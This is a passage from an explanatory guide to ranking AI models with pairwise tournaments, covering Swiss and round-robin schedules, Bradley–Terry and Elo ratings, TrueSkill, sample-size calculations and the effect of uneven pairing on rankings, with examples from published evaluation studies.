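A Swiss system needs more than three models. With three, one sits out each round, and organisers usually count that as a win. After two rounds, the winner is the model that sat out first, as in the knockout. After three rounds, every pair has met, so the schedule is a round-robin.

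A fixed baseline and a knockout also can't reveal non-transitive results. Both use one pairing fewer than there are models, which is just enough to connect them all. The pairings never form a loop, so a Bradley–Terry model fits the results perfectly whatever the missing pairs would have shown. With 20 models, the minimum is 19 pairings. A five-round Swiss system adds 31 that could contradict the fit, and a round-robin adds 171.

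Different baselines can also produce different rankings when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats C 60% of the time instead, so that the majority result in every pairing fits the order A, B, C. Baseline B gives that order, but baseline A gives A, C, B. Baseline C gives B, A, C, so a developer who happened to choose it would rank B first even though A beats both of the others.

Of these schedules, only the round-robin uses all three win rates, but its result depends on which models enter. In the original example, adding an exact copy of C, which has a 50% win rate against C, moves B into first place with an average of 60%, ahead of A at 53% and C at 43%.

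### Twenty models, twenty baselines

Xu and colleagues used real models to test how much the choice of baseline changes a ranking. They took 20 models' published answers to the AlpacaEval prompts and had GPT-4-Turbo compare every pair. They then produced 20 rankings, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only four of the 20 models kept the same position in all the rankings. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in any two rankings.

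Their win-rate matrix contained no cycles between whole models, so these disagreements are the milder kind shown in the modified example. Chance probably adds to them, because with 805 prompts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, enough to reorder close models.

Requiring models to keep their exact positions is also a strict test, because one swap between neighbours moves two models. If 39% of 20 models move, or about eight, four swaps between neighbours could account for all of them. The two rankings would still agree on 186 of the 190 pairs. The result shows that a model's exact rank against one baseline is unreliable, but the overall order may still be reliable.

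Xu and colleagues also compared a Bradley–Terry-rated round-robin with AlpacaEval's own ranking, which uses GPT-4-Turbo as a fixed baseline. They measured how well each agreed with Chatbot Arena's human-preference ranking. The length-controlled rows correct for the judge's preference for longer answers. The last two rows convert the Kendall correlations into numbers of pairs.

| Agreement with Chatbot Arena | Fixed baseline | Round-robin |
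|---|---|---|
| Spearman, uncorrected | 81.4% | 85.4% |
| Spearman, length-controlled | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Kendall, uncorrected | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Kendall, length-controlled | 82.1% | 86.3% |
| Pairs in the opposite order, uncorrected | 35 of 190 | 30 of 190 |
| Pairs in the opposite order, length-controlled | 17 of 190 | 13 of 190 |

Switching from one baseline to 190 pairings corrected four or five pairs, while adjusting for length corrected 17 or 18 and needed no extra judge calls. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from fixing a known bias in the judge than from a fuller schedule.

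These results concern general preference, and the judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, are years old. A newer judge might produce a more consistent matrix, which would make the choice of baseline matter less. The choice could also matter more for safety, if models fail in different ways and each baseline exposes only some of those failures. This experiment doesn't settle either possibility, but a developer can check whether the choice matters, with little extra work, by running a second baseline and comparing the two orders.

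### Swiss-style schedules for AI models

Xu and colleagues propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which adds models to a ranking one at a time to avoid the many comparisons a full round-robin requires.

1. Start the ranking with one model chosen at random.
2. Choose a new model at random from those left. If the ranking already holds *s* models, the newcomer will meet log₂ *s* of them, rounded up, and at least one.
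3. Compare the newcomer with a randomly chosen ranked model on every prompt, and fit Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results so far.
4. Compare it next with the ranked model whose strength is closest to its own, leaving out those it has already met, and fit the strengths again.
5. Repeat step 4 until the newcomer has met its full number of opponents, then add it to the ranking and return to step 2.

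The method resembles a binary search, because each result narrows down where the new model belongs. Ranking 20 models takes 65 pairings, or 104,650 judge calls at two per prompt. That is about a third as many as a round-robin requires, but more than five Swiss rounds require. The reduction is larger when adding to an existing leaderboard, where a 21st model needs five pairings instead of 20.

In repeated trials with random subsets of the 20 models, SWIM's rankings matched Chatbot Arena's almost as closely as the round-robin's did, and both did better than the fixed baseline. But SWIM can miss a cycle in a small field. With three models it makes only two pairings, so in the running example any of the three could finish first, depending on which pair never meets.

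Ordinary Swiss systems have also done well in simulations. *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2021) simulated 32-player tournaments one million times under each of six sets of win probabilities, three from formulas and three from real ratings in chess, football and tennis. For the same number of matches, the Swiss system reproduced the true order most accurately, especially when the whole order counted, not just the winner.

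Two assumptions in these simulations limit how far the results apply to AI models. The win probabilities satisfied strong transitivity, so there were no cycles, and each Swiss pairing was a single match, whereas a pairing of AI models usually covers hundreds of prompts. The simulations therefore show how to handle noisy results between players who have a true order, which is only part of the problem in a safety tournament.

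The *PSYCHEPASS* tournament of AI counsellors comes closer to testing safety, since its 12 criteria include crisis handling and professional ethics. Chen and colleagues ran four Swiss rounds with 12 models, which covers 24 of the 66 possible pairs. To check the schedule, they ranked six of the models with both a Swiss system and a round-robin and found no significant difference in the final ratings. Each model played 600 matches in the Swiss system, 40% fewer than the 1,000 in the round-robin, although the researchers describe the Swiss system as about twice as fast.

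The check was easier than the real tournament because it covered 60% of the possible pairs, compared with 36% in the tournament of 12. The judge also gave verdicts on all 12 criteria for each pairing, so the same pairings had to be used for every criterion. PsyLLM, a model built for counselling, came seventh overall but eleventh on crisis handling, so opponents close to it overall were not necessarily close to it on that criterion. A developer who wants a Swiss ranking on one safety trait should pair the models by their results on that trait.

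### Why the middle of a Swiss table is least certain

Suppose 32 models play five Swiss rounds and the safer model always wins. Each round pairs models with equal records, so half of each group wins and half loses. The table below shows the final standings.

| Wins | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The schedule is enough to identify the safest and least safe models, but 20 of the 32 have two or three wins. Tie-break rules can separate models with the same number of wins, for example by adding up their opponents' scores, but tie-breaks are weaker evidence than a direct comparison. AI tournaments can also use the margin of each win, which helps if the margins follow the Bradley–Terry model.

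Models in the middle of the ranking are also hard to place for reasons unrelated to the schedule. They have close rivals both above and below, and their strengths are often similar.

*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) ranked nine models by their jokes and found this pattern. A full round-robin used 36 comparisons per prompt, and two shorter Swiss schedules used 12 and 8. The table shows the rankings on one of the two sets of prompts.

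| Place | Round-robin | Swiss, 12 per prompt | Swiss, 8 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| 2 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT OSS 120B |
| 4 | HumorGen-7B | GPT OSS 120B | Kimi K2 |
| 5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | HumorGen-7B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 6 | GPT OSS 120B | Qwen 3 32B | HumorGen-7B |
| 7 | Qwen 3 32B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen 3 32B |
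| 8 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| 9 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |

The first, eighth and ninth places never changed. With 12 comparisons per prompt, three of the 36 pairs of models switched order, giving a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the round-robin ranking (the paper reports 0.89). With eight comparisons, five pairs switched and the correlation fell to 0.72. The second set of prompts gives the same two correlations.

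These figures probably make the Swiss schedules look better than they are, because the Swiss verdicts were a subset of the round-robin's and the rankings shared some noise. The data also contained no cycles. Ajayi and Mitra did not include a round-robin on a third of the prompts, which would have used as many comparisons as the longer Swiss schedule. Without it, we can't tell how much of the movement in the rankings comes from Swiss pairing and how much from having fewer comparisons.

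Agreement between judges doesn't show that a short schedule ranks models accurately. On the second set of prompts, the two judges' rankings were identical under the shortest schedule and agreed less closely under the full round-robin. But the shortest schedule put HumorGen-7B sixth for both judges, while the full round-robin had put it third for one and fourth for the other. The short schedule seems to have caused the same error in both rankings.

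Raw win rates are especially misleading here. In the shortest schedule in the table, HumorGen-7B won 66.5% of its matches and came sixth, while GPT OSS 120B won 35.7% and came third. Their opponents differed so much that the two models can be compared only with a rating that accounts for opponents' strength. That correction also has weaknesses, which the next section explains.

Csató (2015), in *Ranking by pairwise comparisons for Swiss-system tournaments*, re-ranked the 149 teams at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, which played 810 of the 11,026 possible pairings. Five rankings that adjusted for opponents' strength were nearly identical, and their Spearman correlation with the official points table was about 0.97. They matched the teams' pre-event ratings more closely than the official table did (about 0.97 against 0.94), which suggests that adjusting for opponents' strength brought the order closer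 to the teams' real strength.

### How many comparisons one pair needs

The number of comparisons depends mainly on how small a difference the developer needs to detect. Let *d* be the distance between the true win rate and 50%. For a test at 95% confidence with an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the number of independent comparisons is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² = 1.96 / d²

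| True win rate | Elo gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 196 |
| 55% | 35 | 784 |
| 52.5% | 17 | 3,136 |

Halving the difference between a model's win rate and 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. The 805 prompts of AlpacaEval are just enough to detect a 55% win rate reliably. If the true rate is 52.5%, a test on 805 prompts detects the difference only about 29% of the time, so a result that isn't significant is weak evidence that two models are equally safe.

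The table counts only decisive comparisons. If two-thirds of comparisons are ties, which can easily happen when failures are rare, detecting a 55% win rate among the rest takes about 2,350 prompts. Judging each pair of answers in both orders doesn't halve the number of prompts needed, because the second verdict mostly corrects for order and adds little new evidence about the models.

Testing many pairs further increases the number of comparisons needed. If 20 models were all equally safe, testing each of the 190 pairs at 95% confidence would produce nine or ten false differences on average. To keep the chance of even one false difference at 5%, the developer can set the significance threshold for each test to 5% divided by 190. Detecting a 55% win rate then takes about 2,000 comparisons per pair instead of 784.

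Comparing two models through a baseline takes more matches than comparing them directly. Suppose X would win 55% of its matches against Y, and the baseline is exactly as strong as Y. To show that X does better than Y against the baseline, each has to play it about 1,570 times. That makes about 3,140 matches, four times as many as X and Y would need if they played each other.

A badly chosen baseline makes this worse. If the baseline is 400 Elo points weaker than Y, then Y beats it 90.9% of the time and X beats it 92.4% of the time. Telling those rates apart takes about 5,150 comparisons per model. A baseline near the middle of the field is therefore more useful for comparing the contestants than one that every serious contestant beats easily on safety.

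### Why reusing prompts weakens these figures

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Many tournaments reach a large number of comparisons by having models answer the same prompts several times. Those comparisons are correlated because, for example, one model may be consistently better on medical questions and the other on requests for legal advice.

If *m* prompts each produce *r* comparisons, and ρ is the correlation between two results on the same prompt, the effective number of independent comparisons is:

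m × r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

With 100 prompts, eight comparisons per prompt and ρ = 0.2, the 800 comparisons are worth about 333 independent ones. At ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 178, which is too few to detect even a 60% win rate with 80% power. The solution is to add new prompts that represent the use the developer cares about, rather than more repeats, because repeats can never raise the total above *m*/ρ, which is 200 at ρ = 0.5.

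In a round-robin, each of the 20 models may answer a prompt only once, but that answer appears in 19 matches, and an unusually bad one can lose them all. A model's 15,295 matches therefore use only 805 answers. All models should still answer the same prompts, but the confidence intervals have to reflect the number of prompts rather than the number of matches.

One way to get intervals for the ratings is to draw 805 prompts at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recompute the ratings from all the matches on each drawn prompt. The spread of the ratings over many such draws gives the intervals. Ajayi and Mitra resampled individual matches instead, although each joke in their round-robin appeared in eight matches. If ρ = 0.2, their intervals would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.5.

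### Choosing pairs as results come in

The developer learns more from a match between two models of similar strength than from a one-sided match. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information from one match about the strength gap is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the first model wins. This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 when one model wins 90% of the time, and 0.01 when it wins 99% of the time.

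In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) used this quantity to choose the pairs in a Swiss system. They simulated 100 items with known values, for which a round-robin takes 4,950 comparisons. With about 550 comparisons, their method and an ordinary Swiss system both recovered the values better than a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs. They report that their method also did slightly better than the round-robin, whose estimates had a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values.

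It is unclear how many comparisons the method saves. The paper first says it needs about 550, a ninth of the round-robin, but later says it needs fewer than 2,500 on average, which could mean about half. The methods compared also differed in how they turned results into ratings, so the gain may not come from the pairing alone. Each simulated item had a single true value, which rules out cycles.

Adaptive pairing is also slower than random pairing, because the developer has to collect and process each round's results before choosing the next pairs, whereas random pairs can all go to the judges at once. The delay hardly matters with a language-model judge but can add days with human judges.

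*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyzes how much adaptive choice can reduce the number of comparisons needed. It defines a model's score as its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent from the rest of the field, and it gives an algorithm for finding the top *k* models.

1. Each model without a place meets a randomly drawn opponent.
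2. The algorithm updates that model's share of wins, along with a margin of error that shrinks as matches accumulate.
3. Once a model's share is clear of the boundary between the top *k* and the rest by more than the margin, the algorithm places it on that side. The model gets no more matches of its own, though others may still draw it as an opponent.
4. The algorithm stops when every model has a place.

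The score equals a model's average win rate in a balanced round-robin, so it works even when the results contain cycles. In the running example, the scores are 60% for A, 50% for B and 40% for C, and given enough matches the algorithm would return the order A, B, C. Because the algorithm draws opponents at random, a model's share of wins estimates its average against the whole field. This doesn't hold in a Swiss system, which picks similar opponents.

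Ignoring constants and logarithms, a fixed schedule needs *n*/*g*² comparisons to find the top *k* of *n* models, where *g* is the gap in score between the *k*th and (*k*+1)th models. An adaptive schedule needs the sum of 1/*g*ᵢ² over all the models, where *g*ᵢ is the gap in score between model *i* and the nearest model on the other side of the top-*k* boundary. The table applies both formulas to finding the safest of 20 models. Its numbers are useful only for comparison with each other.

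| Field | Fixed schedule | Adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Second model 5 points behind, the other 18 models 20 points behind | 8,000 | 1,250 |
| All 19 other models 5 points behind | 8,000 | 8,000 |

In the first field, the algorithm quickly discards the 18 weak models and uses most of its matches on the top two. In the second, every model is equally hard to rule out, so adaptive choice saves no matches. It also saves almost none when the developer wants the complete order of evenly spaced models, because every model is equally close to its neighbours and comparisons can't stop early for any of them. Adaptive choice therefore saves the most matches on questions such as "which model is safest?" or "which three are the least safe?"

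The version of the algorithm with a proven error guarantee needs more matches than most budgets allow. For 20 models and a 10% chance of error, its margin falls below 10 points only after about 20,000 matches per model. With the smaller constants that Heckel and colleagues used in their experiments, this takes about 830 matches per model. Both figures are higher than an ordinary significance test would require because the algorithm checks the results after every match. A developer who tests repeatedly with ordinary 95% intervals and stops at the first significant result will declare far too many false differences.

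Heckel and colleagues also tested what happens when the Bradley–Terry model is slightly wrong. They took ten competitors that followed it exactly and replaced some of the win rates with random numbers. Two adaptive methods that rely on such assumptions became much more likely to pick the wrong winner, while the method based on random opponents kept working. The researchers proved that assuming such a model reduces the number of comparisons only by a logarithmic factor, unless some win rates are close to 0% or 100%. In that case, methods that sort the competitors can need far fewer comparisons. This may happen in a safety tournament if, for example, one competitor refuses nearly every harmful request and another complies with most.

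### Spending a fixed budget

A developer can run a round-robin with fewer than 305,900 judge calls by using fewer prompts per pair. The 30,590 calls in the fixed-baseline schedule would cover about 80 prompts for each of the 190 pairs. Each model would then play about 1,530 matches, compared with 805 for each challenger in the fixed-baseline schedule.

The baseline schedule is less efficient than the thin round-robin because the reference plays in every match and so takes up half of all appearances. For any number of models, the thin round-robin halves the variance of the estimated gap between two challengers if the models are close in strength, the matches are independent and the Bradley–Terry model holds. This result fits the finding by Sziklai and colleagues that comparing the same two players repeatedly is a poor use of matches.

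Using the same 80 prompts for every pair would leave most of the 805 prompts unused, so the developer should spread the full set over the pairs. The developer can arrange the 190 pairings in 19 rounds of ten, with each model playing once per round, and assign two rounds to each prompt in rotation. Every model then plays two matches on every prompt, and each pair meets on about 85 prompts. This takes 32,200 judge calls, 5% more than the baseline schedule and about a tenth of the full round-robin.

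The thin round-robin gives a good overall order, but its 85 prompts per pair are enough to detect only win rates of about 65% or more, so it can't show whether three close models form a cycle. The developer can hold back part of the budget for a second stage, with new prompts for the pairs that matter to the decision. If three models are competing for first place, comparing each pair on 784 new prompts in both orders takes 4,704 more calls. The developer should fix the rule for choosing these pairs before the first stage, so that nobody can add matches until a favoured model comes out ahead.

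This plan works less well with very large fields. Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026), in *SABER-MATH*, had a language model rank 150 candidate documents for each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Comparing every pair once would have taken 11,175 comparisons per problem, while their 20 Swiss rounds took at most 1,500. A developer ranking 150 AI models could spread the pairs over many prompts, but *SABER-MATH* could not because each problem needed its own ranking, so a Swiss system was more practical.

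## Turning match results into ratings

The developer has to choose a rule for turning match results into ratings, and the choice matters most when models have met different opponents. In the shortest *HumorRank* schedule, for example, a rule that adjusted for opponents' strength put one model above another that had won far more of its matches. That adjustment relies on the Bradley–Terry model, and when Bradley–Terry doesn't fit the results, the adjustment can put the AI models in the wrong order.

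### Win counts

The simplest rating is a model's share of the available points:

rating = (wins + ½ × ties) / matches played

Ranking models by wins ignores the order of the matches and assumes nothing about how strengths combine, but it is fair only if every model meets the same opponents equally often. Cao and Zhao could use total wins as the main measure in their debate tournament because each pair met 100 times. A newcomer that had debated only two of the eleven models couldn't be added to that ranking, since its share of wins would depend on which two.

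### Bradley–Terry by maximum likelihood

Let βᵢ be the strength of model i (written sᵢ in the earlier formulas), and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Models i and j play nᵢⱼ matches against each other, and model i wins wᵢ matches across all opponents. The maximum-likelihood strengths are those that make the recorded results most probable.

Raising βᵢ slightly increases the log-probability of each match that i won against j, at a rate of 1 − σ(βᵢ − βⱼ). It lowers the log-probability of each match that i lost to j, at a rate of σ(βᵢ − βⱼ). At the best value these effects cancel, which gives one condition per model:

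Σⱼ nᵢⱼ σ(βᵢ − βⱼ) = wᵢ

The left side is the number of wins that the fitted strengths predict for i. The fit therefore reproduces every model's total wins, but not necessarily its results against any particular opponent.

No formula gives the strengths directly, so software finds them by iteration. Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper already used this procedure:

1. Write πᵢ for exp(βᵢ) and start with πᵢ = 1 for every model.
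2. Replace each πᵢ with wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)].
3. Repeat step 2 until the ratios between the values stop changing, then take logarithms.

In the running example (A beats B 80%, B beats C 80%, C beats A 60%), 100 matches per pair give A 120 wins, B 100 and C 80. The first pass gives values of 1.20, 1.00 and 0.80, and the second gives 1.26, 0.99 and 0.76. Once the values converge, A's is 1.31 times B's, and B's is 1.31 times C's. The natural logarithm of 1.31 is 0.27, so each gap is about 47 Elo points.

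These strengths predict that A beats B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time, but A actually beat B 80% of the time and C 40% of the time. A's predicted total still matches its actual total of 120 wins.

**Undefeated models.** The strengths are finite only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group contains a model that has scored at least part of a point against a model in the other group. A model that wins every match breaks this condition, and its strength grows without limit. A harmlessness tournament could easily include such a model.

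Many analysts avoid infinite ratings by adding a penalty for large strengths. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared strengths from the log-likelihood. If X beats Y in all 100 of their matches, X leads by about 1,256 Elo points with this penalty and by about 583 with one 100 times larger. The matches alone show, with 95% confidence, that X wins at least 97% of the time, which is a lead of at least 607 points. A developer should report that bound instead of a figure that depends on the penalty.

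**Ties.** A tie usually counts as half a win for each model, so wᵢ includes half of i's ties. This moves the ratings closer together. In the earlier example of rare failures, it shrank a lead of about 120 Elo points to less than 2. Dropping ties avoids the shrinkage but leaves fewer matches for pairs that tie often, which unbalances the schedule. A third option is to estimate a separate tie term, as EigenBench does.

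*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts ties on Chatbot Arena as half-wins but excludes "both bad" votes. In a safety tournament, those votes would mark the matches in which both models fail, so the developer should report how many there were.

The same fit can estimate known biases along with the models' strengths. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced two bias terms for votes from battles that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. One accounts for a bias towards the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

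### Why balanced schedules make Bradley–Terry agree with win counts

In a balanced round-robin, the Bradley–Terry order is always the order of total wins. To prove this, suppose every pair plays *n* matches. Divide the fitting condition by *n* and add σ(0) = ½ to both sides, as if each model had also drawn with itself:

Σ over all j of σ(βᵢ − βⱼ) = wᵢ/*n* + ½

The left side is the same function for every model, F(x) = Σⱼ σ(x − βⱼ), evaluated at that model's strength. F increases with x, so a model with more wins has a higher strength, and models with equal wins have equal strengths.

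The proof uses only the fitting condition and does not assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves a more general version in which some models play more often than others. The result still holds if the chance of a pairing is the product of the two models' separate chances of being selected, and a model paired with itself is counted as scoring half a win.

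Real data show the same pattern. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) compared rating rules on two sets of human votes. In the first, 11 models had 501 to 529 matches each, and the Bradley–Terry ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the ranking by win rate. In the second, from Chatbot Arena, 57 models had 954 to 30,416 matches each, and the correlation was 0.91.

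A developer who runs a balanced round-robin can therefore publish win shares without losing information about the order. Bradley–Terry also predicts a win rate for each pair, but the accuracy of these predictions depends on how well Bradley–Terry fits the results.

### What uneven pairing does to the order

Now let A and C meet *k* times as often as each of the other two pairs. Take the number of A–B matches as the unit. B plays two units of matches and wins 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 of them, so its condition is:

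σ(β_B − β_A) + σ(β_B − β_C) = 1

Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), this holds only if β_A − β_B equals β_B − β_C. B is therefore always exactly halfway between the other two. Call each gap x. A's condition is then:

σ(x) + *k*σ(2x) = 0.8 + 0.4*k*

The left side is 0.5 + 0.5*k* at x = 0 and increases with x. When *k* is below 3, the left side is too small at x = 0, so x must be positive and A comes first. When *k* is 3, both sides equal 2 at x = 0, so all three models tie. When *k* is above 3, x is negative and the order reverses.

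| A–C matches for each A–B match | Gap between neighbours, in Elo points | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 241 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 92 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 47 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 14 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 0 | three-way tie |
| 5 | 13 | C, B, A |
| 10 | 23 | C, B, A |

The win rates are the same in every row. The threshold is also three for the other pairs. Playing more than three times as many A–B matches gives the order A, C, B, and playing more than three times as many B–C matches gives B, A, C. Whoever controls the schedule can therefore put any of the three models first.

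Swiss and adaptive schedules create this kind of imbalance by design. If a Swiss system pairs only neighbours and A never meets C, the fit puts A 482 points ahead of C, even though C would beat A. An adaptive schedule that favours pairs with win rates near 50% narrows A's lead, because it selects A–C more often than the two 80–20 pairs.

Bradley–Terry can rank players in the wrong order even when there are no cycles. Tang, Wang and Jin give an example with five players whose win rates satisfy strong transitivity, so their true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of matches, but the schedule never pairs them. Player 3 meets only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 meets only players 1 and 4, losing to player 1 99% of the time and beating player 4 70% of the time. Bradley–Terry then rates player 3 about 640 Elo points above player 2. Player 2 would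 also beat player 5 99% of the time, but the schedule doesn't include that match, so the fit can't account for it. A model's safety rating could be inflated in the same way if the model has met only a weak baseline.

#### Weighting the matches

If every pair has some chance of meeting, the developer can correct the imbalance by weighting each match by one divided by the probability of its pairing. With 300 A–C matches and 100 for each of the other pairs, an A–C match counts one-third as much as the others. The fitted ratings then give the order A, B, C with gaps of 47 points, as in the balanced round-robin. Chiang and colleagues describe this weighting for Chatbot Arena. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same reason for using it, which is that without the weighting, pairs that meet often have more influence on the scores when the Bradley–Terry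 model is false.

This correction makes the ratings noisier when some matches carry large weights. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* warned of wider confidence intervals and more ties when it announced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025. Weighting also can't supply results for pairs that never met, and a five-round Swiss system with 20 models leaves 140 of the 190 pairs unplayed. Adding some randomly drawn pairings to each round gives every pair a chance of meeting, though the rarest pairs will then carry large weights.

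On general preference data the correction may make little difference. Daynauth and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect on their Arena results. A possible explanation comes from Tang, Wang and Jin, who found that Arena votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model but that modelling every pair separately didn't improve predictions. Their first test did not reject the model on 1.49 million votes over 129 models, but a later version did (p = 0.001). They also predicted each vote from the earlier ones and measured the average log loss, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693. Online Elo, which uses one number per model, scored 0.6607, and a separate win rate for every pair scored 0.6619.

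Safety results may depart further, for example if one model resists a kind of attack that defeats its rivals. A developer can fit the ratings with and without weights from the same matches. If the models' order changes, the ranking depends on the schedule.

### Online Elo and the order of matches

Online Elo updates both models' ratings after each match and then discards the result. If A has rating R_A and B has R_B, A's expected score E is its Bradley–Terry win probability on the Elo scale, 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A's new rating is R_A + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K sets the step size, and chess organisations commonly use 16 or 32.

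Elo gives recent matches more weight than old ones. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, K is 32, and each wins ten of 20 matches. A finishes about 130 points behind B if A wins the first ten and B the last ten, and about 130 points ahead if the order is reversed. Bradley–Terry rates them equal in both cases.

Random order removes the systematic advantage but leaves noise that more matches don't reduce. If two models are equally strong, each match moves the gap between their Elo ratings up or down by about K points, and the gap also shrinks on average by about K/347 of its size. The gap's long-run standard deviation is therefore √(173.7 × K), which is about 75 points for K = 32 and 13 for K = 1. A gap estimated with Bradley–Terry has a standard error of 11 points after 1,000 matches, and this error keeps falling with more matches. Lowering K reduces the noise in Elo ratings but slows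 their movement away from their starting values. With K = 1, about 37% of any initial error in the gap remains after 347 matches between the two models.

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this problem when many language-model evaluations used online Elo. They simulated 1,000 matches between two models and recomputed the ratings after shuffling the results. When the better model won at least 60% of matches, the order of play hardly mattered. Near 50%, ratings from a single order often put the wrong model ahead, and they recommended averaging over at least 100 random orders.

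Averaging ratings over shuffled match orders removes only the noise from the order of play, not the chance in the match results. A model with a true win rate of 51% wins fewer than half of 1,000 matches about a quarter of the time.

Daynauth and colleagues later averaged Elo ratings over 10,000 match orders, did this twice, and found that two models swapped ranks between the runs. They conclude that Elo is unsuitable for ranking language models. However, with their K of 25, match order should shift such an average by less than one point, so the two models were probably almost exactly level. The better reason to avoid online Elo is that Bradley–Terry uses the same formula for win probabilities and needs no shuffling.

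One of Daynauth and colleagues' results does favour Elo. On held-out Arena matches, Elo's predictions had an F1 score of 0.90, against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. The F1 score here compares predicted and actual numbers of wins. They attribute the gap to Bradley–Terry overrating models with lopsided records. That explanation is hard to reconcile with how Bradley–Terry ratings are fitted, because maximum likelihood finds the ratings that make the training matches most probable, and the held-out matches came from the same set of votes.

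Sequential updating makes sense when competitors change, as chess players do. Tang, Wang and Jin show that online Elo is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for adjusting predictions as data arrive. If its step size shrinks suitably, its average prediction loss approaches that of the best fixed Bradley–Terry ratings, even if no fixed ratings fit the results exactly. Elo therefore converges on the same answer as Bradley–Terry for the same mix of pairings, including the reversed order when A and C meet too often.

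A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve between its first match and its last. If a provider updates a model during the tournament, the developer can enter the new version as a separate competitor and keep using Bradley–Terry.

### TrueSkill and the question of stability

Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published TrueSkill in 2006 for matching players in online games. It gives each model an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty u. A constant *b* describes how much performance varies from match to match. When i beats j, the rule first computes:

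c² = 2*b*² + uᵢ² + uⱼ²  and  t = (μᵢ − μⱼ)/c

It then updates the ratings:

- μᵢ rises by (uᵢ²/c) × v(t), and μⱼ falls by (uⱼ²/c) × v(t).
- uᵢ² shrinks by a factor of 1 − (uᵢ²/c²) × v(t) × (v(t) + t), and uⱼ² shrinks in the same way.

Here v(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t divided by the area under the curve to the left of t. It is large when the result is surprising. Many versions also add a small constant to u² before each match so that new results can always change the ratings.

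With Cao and Zhao's settings, every model starts with μ = 25 and u = 8.33, and *b* is 4.5. After a first match between two newcomers, the winner has a skill of 29.1 and the loser 20.9, while both uncertainties fall to 7.23. In effect, TrueSkill is online Elo with a step size that is separate for each model and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Glicko, an older system, works in much the same way but uses the logistic curve. TrueSkill and Glicko both process matches in sequence, so the order can affect the result.

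Cao and Zhao chose TrueSkill because they considered it more stable when a new model joins. They added a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B to their eleven models and refitted the ratings. DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry score rose by 18 points, while its TrueSkill score fell by 2.6.

| | Bradley–Terry | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, before and after | 1963 → 1981 | 492.0 → 489.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before and after | 1881 → 1904 | 468.1 → 468.2 |
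| DeepSeek V3's lead over Claude | 82 → 77 | 23.9 → 21.2 |
| Change in that lead | −6% | −11% |
| Distance from first to eleventh, before | 948 | 210 |

Most of the change in the Bradley–Terry scores comes from fixing their average at 1500 both before and after the newcomer joins. The newcomer scores 1244, so the other eleven models have to rise by about 23 points on average to compensate. Each rose by 18 to 28 points. Adding the same amount to all eleven scores doesn't change the predictions about who beats whom among them.

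The units differ too. After subtracting the average shift of the eleven models, DeepSeek V3's score moved by 0.6% of the gap between first and eleventh place under Bradley–Terry and by 1.2% under TrueSkill. The Bradley–Terry scores aren't on the usual Elo scale, where DeepSeek V3's 720-point lead over the original Llama would mean that Llama wins 1.6% of their debates. Llama actually won 17%. Neither rule changed the order of the eleven models, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer TrueSkill.

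A developer can make published scores more stable by fixing one reference model's score at a constant, though the other scores can still move. To keep all the old scores from moving, the developer can freeze them and fit only the new model's strength β by solving Σⱼ nⱼ σ(β − βⱼ) = w. This works with any schedule, but the developer then can't use the new matches to correct the old scores.

### Confidence intervals for ratings

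For two models that play each other *n* times, the standard error of the Elo gap is approximately:

173.7 / √(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*))

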